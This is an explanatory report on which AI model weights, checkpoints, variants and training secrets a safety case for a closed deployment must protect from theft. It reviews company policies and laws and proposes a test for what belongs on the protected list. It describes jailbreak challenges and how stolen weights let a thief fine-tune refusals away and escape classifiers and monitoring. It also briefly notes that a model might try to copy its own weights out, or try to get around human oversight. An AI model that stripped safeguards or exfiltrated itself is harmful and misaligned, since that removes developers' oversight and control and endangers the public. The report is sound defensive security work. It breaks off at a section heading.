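# Which model files and secrets a safety case for a closed AI deployment must protect

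## Why the safety of a closed deployment depends on keeping weights secret

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and some code that runs them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, and together the weights determine what the model produces for a given input. During training, an algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them each time the model makes mistakes on its examples, until the model performs well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most of what that money buys is in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission if they also have suitable code and enough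 computing power.

In a closed deployment, the developer keeps the model's weights, and users reach the model only through servers that the developer or a partner runs. Users may type into a chat application or write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers train the model further through the API, without giving them the weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), they can then no longer withdraw access, moderate use or see what users do.

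A developer that keeps the weights secret can use safeguards to limit misuse. It can build some into the model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. It can add others around the model by filtering requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and checking who holds an account.

A developer that wants to show that all this is enough may write a safety case. The definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, comes from a British defence standard: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The simplest version for misuse is an inability case, which argues that the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all. Once a model can, the developer has to argue from its safeguards instead. For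 a closed deployment, that argument usually runs like this:

1. Without safeguards, the model could give real help to someone attempting serious harm, such as building a biological weapon.
2. People outside the company can reach the model only through the company's servers, where safeguards apply to every request.
3. The safeguards stop most misuse, or make it so slow that few people would persist.
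4. If the safeguards weaken, the developer will notice and will repair them or restrict access in time.
5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

### What changes when someone else runs the model

If someone steals the weights, the claim that outsiders can reach the model only through the company's servers is no longer true. The claims that the company can stop misuse and notice trouble then fail too, at least for the thief, because they cover only traffic on those servers. Theft does not affect the claim that the model is dangerous without safeguards.

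Filters are separate programs, so a thief who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. The developer also has no account to ban and no log for an analyst to read. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it travels with the stolen file, but a thief may be able to remove it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that models can lose their safety training after malicious or even innocent fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). A thief could then pass the stripped version on, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns of an unconstrained model being redistributed at scale.

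Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data holds up better against theft than filters or refusals do, because a thief who disables those still has to put the knowledge back. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples from training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. They also note that this filtering is error-prone at scale and can make the model lose useful abilities. Theft therefore weakens an inability case less than a case built on filters and monitoring, though an inability case must still account for what a thief could train back in.

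The damage is also permanent. A developer that discovers a new way around its filters can update the filters for every user at once, but it cannot change copies of the model on other people's machines, whether the weights were stolen or published on purpose.

Stealing a closed model adds little danger if a published model can already give the same harmful help. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, so the extra danger from a given theft may shrink fairly quickly. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that weights are secure.

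### How Anthropic's safeguards report treats theft

Anthropic, which develops Claude, publicly made an argument of this type when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which covers misuse through the company's own services, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this tier, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

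Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the redacted public version of the company's argument that it met the deployment standard. The report assumes that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so would want a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards across a whole subject without making the answers much worse. The company's main defence is a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. It backs these up with slower offline monitoring, vetting of customers who need exemptions, rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks, and outside firms that watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

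The evidence for the classifiers is fairly strong but indirect. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. The challenge tested earlier classifiers than those Anthropic later deployed, and the company says the deployed system might be less robust.

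Results from the same challenge suggest that a thief would gain better answers as well as time. Anthropic compared answers from successful jailbreaks with answers from a version of the model trained to help with everything. The unrestricted version gave more of the relevant detail on seven of the eight questions, and on one of them it averaged 9.6 points against 6.0. Part of the gap probably arose because contestants tended to move on as soon as they had a passing answer. Still, jailbreaking tends to make answers worse, and a person running stolen weights with the refusals trained out need not accept that loss.

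Anthropic then considers seven ways someone might get dangerous help. It thinks a publicly known universal jailbreak is the most likely, and expects effective ones to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Two of the other routes involve stealing the weights. In one, the attacker steals them to have a private model without the ASL-3 safeguards. In the other, someone else steals them and makes an unguarded version widely available, which the attacker then uses. Anthropic calls stealing the weights "very challenging for the vast majority of attackers" and considers the second route unlikely as well, because the thief would also have to spread the model without the company noticing and acting to shut it down.

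Both judgements depend on the security standard, and none of the classifier tests bears on either. Anthropic's companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the standard and says directly that stolen weights would let an attacker run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. The attacker would then have the sustained access that Anthropic's threat model treats as the main danger. A footnote adds that the company's red-teaming tests, in which hired or invited attackers try to beat the safeguards, might be impossible to pass if the weights were released, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

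The security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, around ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. The stated reason for excluding the outside groups is that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their own ability to do harm. That may well be right about a state with its own weapons laboratories, but it does not address the risk that such a state steals the weights and later leaks them, sells them or loses them to someone less capable. The safety argument then depends on Anthropic noticing the spread in time, which is hard when people pass the file around privately.

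### What the published template assumes

Anthropic at least lists theft. A reader who takes a published template as a guide could leave it out altogether. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote the most detailed public example of how to turn tests of safeguards into a claim about risk. Their top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a class of risk above some threshold. Three claims support it:

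- The only way the assistant could raise the risk that far is by helping novices along one particular path to harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the help that novices get will not push the risk over the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the deployment lasts.

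Most of the work goes into the claim about novices getting help through a guarded model, and the mathematics shows how much rests on it. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer computes this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the deployment adds.

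Safeguards enter the calculation through a single term, E(r), which is the time an attacker needs to evade them for r requests. The red team's job is to measure this time. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would make five useful requests a day, or 50 in ten days. If evading the safeguards for those 50 requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success, and many novices will give up before then.

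The 60 days no longer apply to a person with stolen weights. Somebody has to steal the file and train out the refusals, but only once, however many requests follow, and a single capable group can do this for every novice who later gets a copy. The curve for the guarded assistant then becomes the same as the curve for the unguarded one, which the developer has already conceded is too dangerous to offer.

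The template plans for a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that appears overnight, and with their example settings the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They allow the developer one month to respond. If nothing else works, the developer restricts access to the assistant. This last resort makes the month long enough, but it works only while the developer controls every copy of the model. If the model is stolen, shutting down the developer's own service does not stop the stolen copy.

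None of the template's numbered claims mentions weights. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place assumes that the weights stay secret. The template supports this claim with the developer's own procedural commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. For a model worth stealing, that judgement needs its own security argument and evidence. The template is limited to safeguards on an API and isn't presented as complete. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a sketch for a different danger, states a broader version of the assumption explicitly, saying that the argument can fail if someone steals the weights or the "key insights necessary to reproduce the system".

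### Many files under one name

In practice, a developer has many weight files to protect, even though all of these arguments are worded as if "the weights" were one file. Training happens in stages, and each stage produces its own weights.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave. During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the unfinished weights.

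Post-training turns the base model into a product. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that people prefer or that software verifies, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Much of the model's refusal behaviour comes from this stage. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, and each round can produce another set of weights.

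Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. Developers use it during post-training and again after release to update the model, and customers use it to adapt the model to a particular job. Engineers also copy the finished model, sometimes in a more compact form, to the machines that serve it.

A developer may therefore hold dozens of variants, meaning sets of weights that led up to the released model or descend from it. They differ in their abilities, their safeguards and who has access to them. If the developer claims in a safety case that "the weights are secure", it has to specify which of these files it means. It also has to state whether a thief could get the same dangerous ability by taking something else, such as the code or the knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

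## How company policies and laws define what must be protected

A developer that has to state which files its safety case covers can start from the security policies AI companies have written for their most capable models and the rules lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written for such models. Their wording nearly always protects "weights" or "parameters". The policies and rules seldom specify whether these terms cover a partly trained checkpoint, a version without refusals or a compressed copy as well as the finished model, and they mention anything other than weight files even less often.

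Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines weights as a model's learnable parameters. On a plain reading, this definition covers checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, which also consist of learned parameters. It does not cover a description of how to train the model. RAND dealt with such algorithmic insights separately in 2026.

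The 2024 RAND report also proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 those organisations' highest-priority operations. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses these levels to recommend how well to protect the weights of models with particular dangerous abilities from theft. Because the levels cover only which attackers a developer is defending against, the developer still has to specify which files it is defending.

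### Anthropic

In its May 2025 explanation of how it met the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic said that the standard focuses on model weights. The company's wider security programme covers cloud infrastructure, customer data and "non-model-weight IP" (other intellectual property, which would include training methods), but its claim to have met ASL-3 does not depend on protecting them.

The passage does not distinguish the weights of the public model from those of its variants. The matching deployment standard mentions one variant, a version with reduced safeguards that Anthropic may share with trusted users if other controls compensate. This version may be the same file with some filters switched off, in which case there is nothing new to steal. But if Anthropic trained it separately to refuse less, it is a second file that would be more convenient for a thief. The security standard presumably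 covers that file as "model weights", but a reviewer has to infer this.

In October 2024, Anthropic had described a wider set of assets in its non-binding plans for ASL-3. The plans, which are still on the page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to its policy, list training techniques and hyperparameters among the sensitive assets that the company would open only to certain roles. (Hyperparameters are settings for a training run, such as how far each step may change the weights.) The plans also include monitoring access to "model weights and high value IP". Anthropic therefore meant to guard some algorithmic secrets in practice, even though it did not write them into the standard.

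In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its commitments on distillation, which is training a copycat model on large numbers of another model's answers, without access to its weights. Anthropic's ASL-2 standard, the tier below ASL-3, had included a commitment to protect against such attacks. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped this commitment because models at that tier were not yet capable enough to be harmful, while distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. Seven months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a more capable model, but none of the main criteria in the ASL-3 security standard is about distillation.

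Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped listing required controls for future models and instead described the argument that a developer should be able to make. It also separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. The wording on theft is in the recommendations, and its scope grows with the danger:

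- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "theft of model weights".
- If a model could help make novel weapons of this kind, the argument has to hold against well-resourced groups as well. It also has to cover unauthorised access to models and unauthorised changes to them, including through "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic thinks this would probably take security close to SL4.
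- If a model could automate the work of top research teams, the argument has to hold against groups with the backing of leading states, and against employees with the highest level of access. The developer must also account for internal tools that are less restricted than its products.

The word "modified" covers misuse that a rule about theft alone would miss. An employee could retrain a copy of the model on the company's own machines to remove its refusals, and then use it there without any file leaving the building. The mention of less restricted internal tools is also useful. However, it appears only in the recommendation for the most capable models, although a version without refusals could help a weapon-maker well before the model can automate research.

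Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has the same wording on theft, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. For both kinds of weapons risk, Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. Its plans therefore still depend on the 2025 standard, which treats "model weights" as a single category.

The policy also requires regular Risk Reports describing the security measures and other protections for each model in scope, including all publicly deployed models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also include a model it uses only internally if that model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) than models in an earlier report. Misuse by a thief is not part of this test. A helpful-only version of a public model might be no better at research and no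 more misaligned than the original. In that case Anthropic would not have to include it, even though it might be the most useful file in the company for someone planning an attack.

Anthropic can voluntarily include more models, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on how it covers unreleased ones. The report also places its section on weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by AI systems inside the company. Those systems may include the model itself, which could try to copy its own weights out.

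### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, requires security controls for any model that reaches a "High" threshold of capability, even while the model is still in development. The appendix on these controls covers topics from threat modelling to outside audits but does not mention weights. It refers instead to limiting access to models, systems and data. That wording could cover a training recipe as well as a checkpoint, but an auditor could not use it to work out which files OpenAI should protect.

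The framework is more specific about which models OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities. These include every frontier model that it plans to offer to outsiders, as well as updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI also tests a checkpoint if it expects a model to pose a severe risk before release. According to a footnote, if a parent model did not reach the High threshold, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think that their abilities have increased significantly.

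The footnote does not cover models derived from a parent that did reach the threshold, which matter more for a safety case about a dangerous closed model. OpenAI would presumably treat a quantized copy of a High model as High. How it would treat a small distilled model is less clear, because that model may not have kept the dangerous ability.

The testing rules raise two further problems related to theft. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses, and notes that this may require a separate variant. Such a variant would be particularly attractive to thieves, but the security appendix does not name it. OpenAI also fits its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of a test it would run if it planned to release the weights. A closed model may not get that test, in which case its measured abilities could be lower than what a thief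 would get after some further training.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

OpenAI wrote its other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document does name the company's critical assets, "including model weights, training data, and customer data". The word "including" leaves room for algorithmic secrets, but OpenAI does not mention them. None of the Anthropic standards described above names training data as something to protect from theft. The framework's list of security measures refers to "unreleased model weights" in one row and "unreleased model parameters" in the next, without explaining whether they mean different things.

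This document covers models that OpenAI has deployed to outsiders and that meet the legal definitions. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", in connection with a model's attempts to get around human oversight. As in Anthropic's Risk Reports, an internal model is in scope because of what it might do by itself. But the document's definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from the "storage" of a model, which fits the theft of an undeployed model file. A reviewer could reasonably ask OpenAI whether the scope statement or the risk definition governs a helpful-only model on a research server.

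Other developers will probably use similar wording, since one document can serve both legal regimes. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template based mainly on the European code of practice, with California's law among its secondary sources. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either.

### European and American law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter must protect a model against theft and unauthorised release throughout its life. This duty ends only when they make the model's parameters available for anyone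 to download or securely delete them. A model that the company no longer offers therefore still needs protection while a copy exists.

The code protects "unreleased" parameters, which could mean either parameters that have not been released or the parameters of a model that has not been released as a product. Since the duty lasts until the parameters are published or deleted, "unreleased" must refer to the parameters themselves. The code therefore still covers a model that a company released as a product two years ago if its parameters were never released.

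The code calls for an internal register of all devices and locations that hold model parameters. This is close to a list of holdings, where a holding is one artifact in one place under one custodian. A developer that kept the register properly would know how many copies of the parameters it has, but would still have to work out what a thief could do with each.

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Stealing such a model usually adds little danger, but a model may be weaker overall than a published one and still be better at the dangerous task that a safety case is about, especially if the developers of the published model filtered that subject out of its training data. The exemption is safer if the developer compares the models on that specific task.

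Guidelines that the Commission issued in the same month help determine which variants count as the same model. Under them, a model's life starts with its large pretraining run, and later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model. On this reading, a checkpoint, the base model, a helpful-only version and each later update are all legally one model, and the developer cannot exclude one by renaming it. Customer fine-tunes are harder to classify. The guidelines treat a customer who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few customers use nearly that much. A distilled model with its own pretraining run seems to count as a separate model.

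California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law covers both tampering and theft more plainly than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does.

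SB 53 defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It defines a frontier model as a broadly useful model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. These definitions give a regulator something definite to enforce, but they produce odd results in some cases. An early checkpoint may fall below the threshold while one from a few weeks later in the same training run exceeds it. A distilled model may never reach the threshold, even if it learned a dangerous ability from a model that did. It is also debatable whether an adapter's parameters are "in" a frontier model before someone loads the two together.

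SB 53 also requires less than the definition suggests. Developers must describe their security practices and follow what they publish, but the law doesn't prescribe particular controls. They must report theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A safety case needs a stricter rule because its argument fails once the weights leave the developer's control, which may happen long before anyone is hurt.

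The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if it had cost enough to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to California's law. Whether or not the distillation provision survives, the idea is useful in a safety case. A distilled model belongs on the list of files to protect because of what it learned from the original model, and the compute used to train it is a poor measure of that.

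The US government also briefly tried to control the export of weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The rule does not define developers' duties now, but American officials drew much the same boundary in it as the drafters of the European code did.

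### Narrow and broad definitions

The case for protecting only the weights is mainly practical. A weight file has a size, a location and an access record. An auditor can ask for a list of every copy and check it against the disks, and two auditors should count about the same number of copies. A regulator can determine whether a developer broke the rule. These checks don't work well for knowledge. An engineer who remembers how the company fixed an unstable training run still has that knowledge outside work, and a policy against its "theft" would be hard to enforce or even define.

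A narrow definition also helps a company focus. If everything from the weights to meeting notes counts as critical, staff will ask for exceptions until the label means little. Broad wording can leave auditors with nothing definite to check, as with the security appendix in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

Thieves can choose what to steal. If a company guards its production model closely but leaves a checkpoint of nearly equal ability on a less protected research cluster, a sensible thief would take the checkpoint. The company could then truthfully report that its released weights are safe while someone else runs a model with the same dangerous ability. The theft of a training recipe could have the same result if the thief has enough computing power to use it. A safety case is a claim about who can get the dangerous ability, so a definition that leaves out some of the ways to get it makes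 the claim easier to audit but less likely to be true.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a definition can be broad in two ways. It can cover more versions of the weights, such as checkpoints, helpful-only models and quantized copies. A developer can count and guard these files in the same way as the released model, so including them keeps almost all the advantages of a narrow definition. A definition can also cover things other than weights, such as training methods. This makes auditing harder and requires evidence that a thief could turn the knowledge into a working model.

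It therefore makes sense for a safety case to start with all trained parameters that the developer or its partners hold, which is close to RAND's definition, and to remove items only for a stated reason. None of the company policies is enough as it stands. The EU code, read with the Commission's guidelines, comes closest to being enough for versions of the same model, but its exemption and its handling of distilled models need care. A developer can comply with all these rules and still have a gap in its argument, because they were not written as premises for a safety case.

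The table compares the main definitions. "Not named" means that the wording on security does not mention the item, not that the company or lawmaker decided to leave it unprotected.

| Definition | Released model's weights | Checkpoints and internal versions | Fine-tuned, quantized or distilled versions | Training data | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Covered | Covered on a plain reading | Covered on a plain reading | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
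| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (2025) | Covered | Not named | Not named | Not named | Left to the wider security programme |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (2026) | Covered | Less restricted internal tools, for the most capable models only | "Modified" weights, for the more dangerous models; other versions not named | Not named | Not named |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Not named; general wording on access to models | Not named; some checkpoints tested | Not named; some versions tested | Not named; general wording on data | Not named |
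| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Covered | "Unreleased" weights covered; kinds not named | Not named | Covered | Not named |
| EU code with Commission guidelines (2025) | Covered until published or deleted | Covered as the same model | Developer's own fine-tunes covered; distilled models unclear | Outside the wording on parameters | Outside the wording on parameters |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Covered above 10^26 operations | Covered above 10^26 operations | Unclear for adapters; distilled models outside if below the threshold | Outside the wording on weights | Outside the wording on weights |

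## A test for whether an artifact belongs on the list

A safety case is a claim about who can get a dangerous ability, so whether an artifact needs protection depends on what a thief could do with it. None of the company policies and laws described above contains a test for this, so the test below is original to this report.

Let T be the level of harmful help that the safety case treats as unacceptable. Let B be the attacker budget, meaning the money, computing power, data and skill that a thief can spend on turning a stolen artifact into a working capability. An artifact is in scope if both of these conditions hold:

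1. A thief who spends at most B can turn the artifact into a system that reaches T.
2. The same thief could not reach T for B without the artifact.

If money is the only limit, the two conditions combine into

C(a) ≤ B < C(0)

where C(a) is the lowest cost of reaching T for someone who has artifact a and everything that is public, and C(0) is the lowest cost for someone who has only the public material. Money is a simplification, since a group with plenty of it may still fail to find a rare skill or enough chips. But the formula shows that an artifact matters over a range of budgets. A thief with less than C(a) can't make use of it, and a thief with C(0) or more doesn't need it.

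"Without the artifact" has to mean with public material only, excluding the developer's own service. A developer may hold two files of nearly equal ability. If the comparison allowed the thief to steal the second file instead of the first, neither would be in scope and the developer could leave both unguarded. If the comparison included the developer's service, a company with weak filters could argue that theft adds nothing because a thief could get the same help by jailbreaking the product, so poor safeguards would shorten the list.

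Some artifacts are useful only in combination, such as an encrypted weight file and its key. The developer should test the pair together and list both if the pair meets the conditions.

### Setting the threshold and the budget

T comes from the safety case. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

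A developer has to run the test separately for each threshold, because a file can be in scope for one but not another. A model that falls just short of a threshold may also be in scope, since a thief could train it further.

B is harder to set, partly because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. Clymer and colleagues' template is about novices with little money. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers small groups with limited resources for known weapons, and moderately resourced teams for novel ones. These descriptions help define T because they specify whom the model would have to help. But the thief may be a richer group that passes a finished model on to such users, so B should be the budget of the best-resourced thief that the safety case has to withstand.

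A higher B can shorten the list. A state with its own weapons laboratories may be able to reach T without stealing anything, in which case no file meets the second condition at that state's budget. A developer that tested only at this budget would have an empty list, even though a criminal group might need the same files to reach T. It is safer to test several budgets up to the largest and list every artifact that meets both conditions at any of them.

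Removing safeguards is usually a small part of the cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can only make tampering more burdensome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models to disable their safeguards. For the first condition, a developer therefore has to estimate what removal would cost and can't rely on the argument that its model's refusals are impossible to remove.

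Using a model can also be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack against a corporate network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt using 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's prices. Developing a leading system from scratch is at the other extreme of cost. An artifact's place between these extremes depends on what kind of variant it is.

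### Three cases

The complete weights of a model can belong on the list even if the company has never released it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in August that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Suppose that a model like this, without its refusals, could help a small group make a known biological weapon, and that no public model could. If removing the refusals and running the model cost $200,000, a criminal group with $1 million could afford that but could not develop an equivalent model. The weights would therefore be in scope.

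The weights of Claude Opus 4.6 (a model released in February 2026) can be out of scope if a safety case sets T at this model's ability to complete short, specific hacking tasks. AISI tested models on 70 such tasks and found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the two models similar on cyber tasks. Someone who wants this ability can download GLM-5.2 for free instead of stealing the weights of Opus 4.6.

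If T is instead the ability to carry out a long attack without human help, the comparison with GLM-5.2 would not have been enough to take the Opus 4.6 weights off the list. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

The third case is a model whose developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which such filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject, although it was ineffective in one experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Restoring the missing knowledge takes specialised data and people who understand it. Suppose reaching T would cost $2 million starting from the stolen model and $20 million starting from the best public model, because the stolen one is better at everything else. The file is then out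 of scope for a thief with $100,000, who could not reach T from either model, and in scope for one with $5 million, who could reach it only from the stolen model. It is out of scope again for a thief with $50 million, who could reach T from the public model.

### When a public model can do the same

Public models can change the answer within months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to trusted defenders. It described the model as the first AI able to build sophisticated cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish by itself. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest open-weight model also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the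 time.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but evidence from outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If T is the ability to build exploits like these, then C(0) is already around $1,000, and a closed file meets the second condition only for thieves who have less than that to spend.

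This does not prove that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, reports that GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Mythos Preview was announced around that earlier time, so the comparison could fall before or after its announcement. The weights of Mythos Preview might be out of scope if T is building browser exploits but still in scope if T is something more demanding.

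By one measure, the general gap between open-weight and closed models in late 2026 is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the leading open-weight models and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched them. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

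Other measures disagree, in both directions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted in October that a different index from the same testing company put Kimi ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which it only matched in Raschka's comparison. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and gives a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, even by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate.

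There is much less evidence on individual dangerous abilities. In July AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, but it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. On biology, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models and refused none of the tasks.

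A developer therefore can't take a file off the list just because it is older than the average gap. The developer has to test the best public models on the task T describes, and give them the fine-tuning and other help an attacker would. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

These gaps also compare only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who stole one of those would have a larger lead over public models than the published gap.

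If a file comes off the list because a public model reaches T, it will normally stay off for that T, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies of that model.

### Whether a file matters if it is not unique

Some people will object that harms add up. A second source of dangerous help can be cheaper or more reliable than the first and can reach people who would never have used it. If each company excuses its weak security by pointing to someone else's model, the total risk can be high even though no company seems to add much.

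In its February risk report, Anthropic assesses both "marginal" and "absolute" risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The second condition of the inclusion test concerns only marginal risk, so the objection is right that the test leaves out absolute risk.

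The test avoids the worst version of the problem because it compares an artifact only with public material. If two companies have equally dangerous secret models, neither can use the other's model as a reason to leave its own unprotected, since a thief can download neither. If a public model reaches T, guarding an equivalent private file won't keep the ability from anyone, so the effort is better directed at files that still give a thief something new. A stolen file that makes the harm much cheaper to cause will still pass the test at a lower budget, as long as the developer tests several budgets.

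The objection still applies in close cases. A public model that only just reaches T may fail often or need expert handling, and a single threshold doesn't capture those differences. A developer should remove a file from the list only if the public alternative comfortably reaches T. Removed files still need ordinary security because they may be valuable to competitors. The developer can report absolute risk separately, as Anthropic does.

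### One file behind two products

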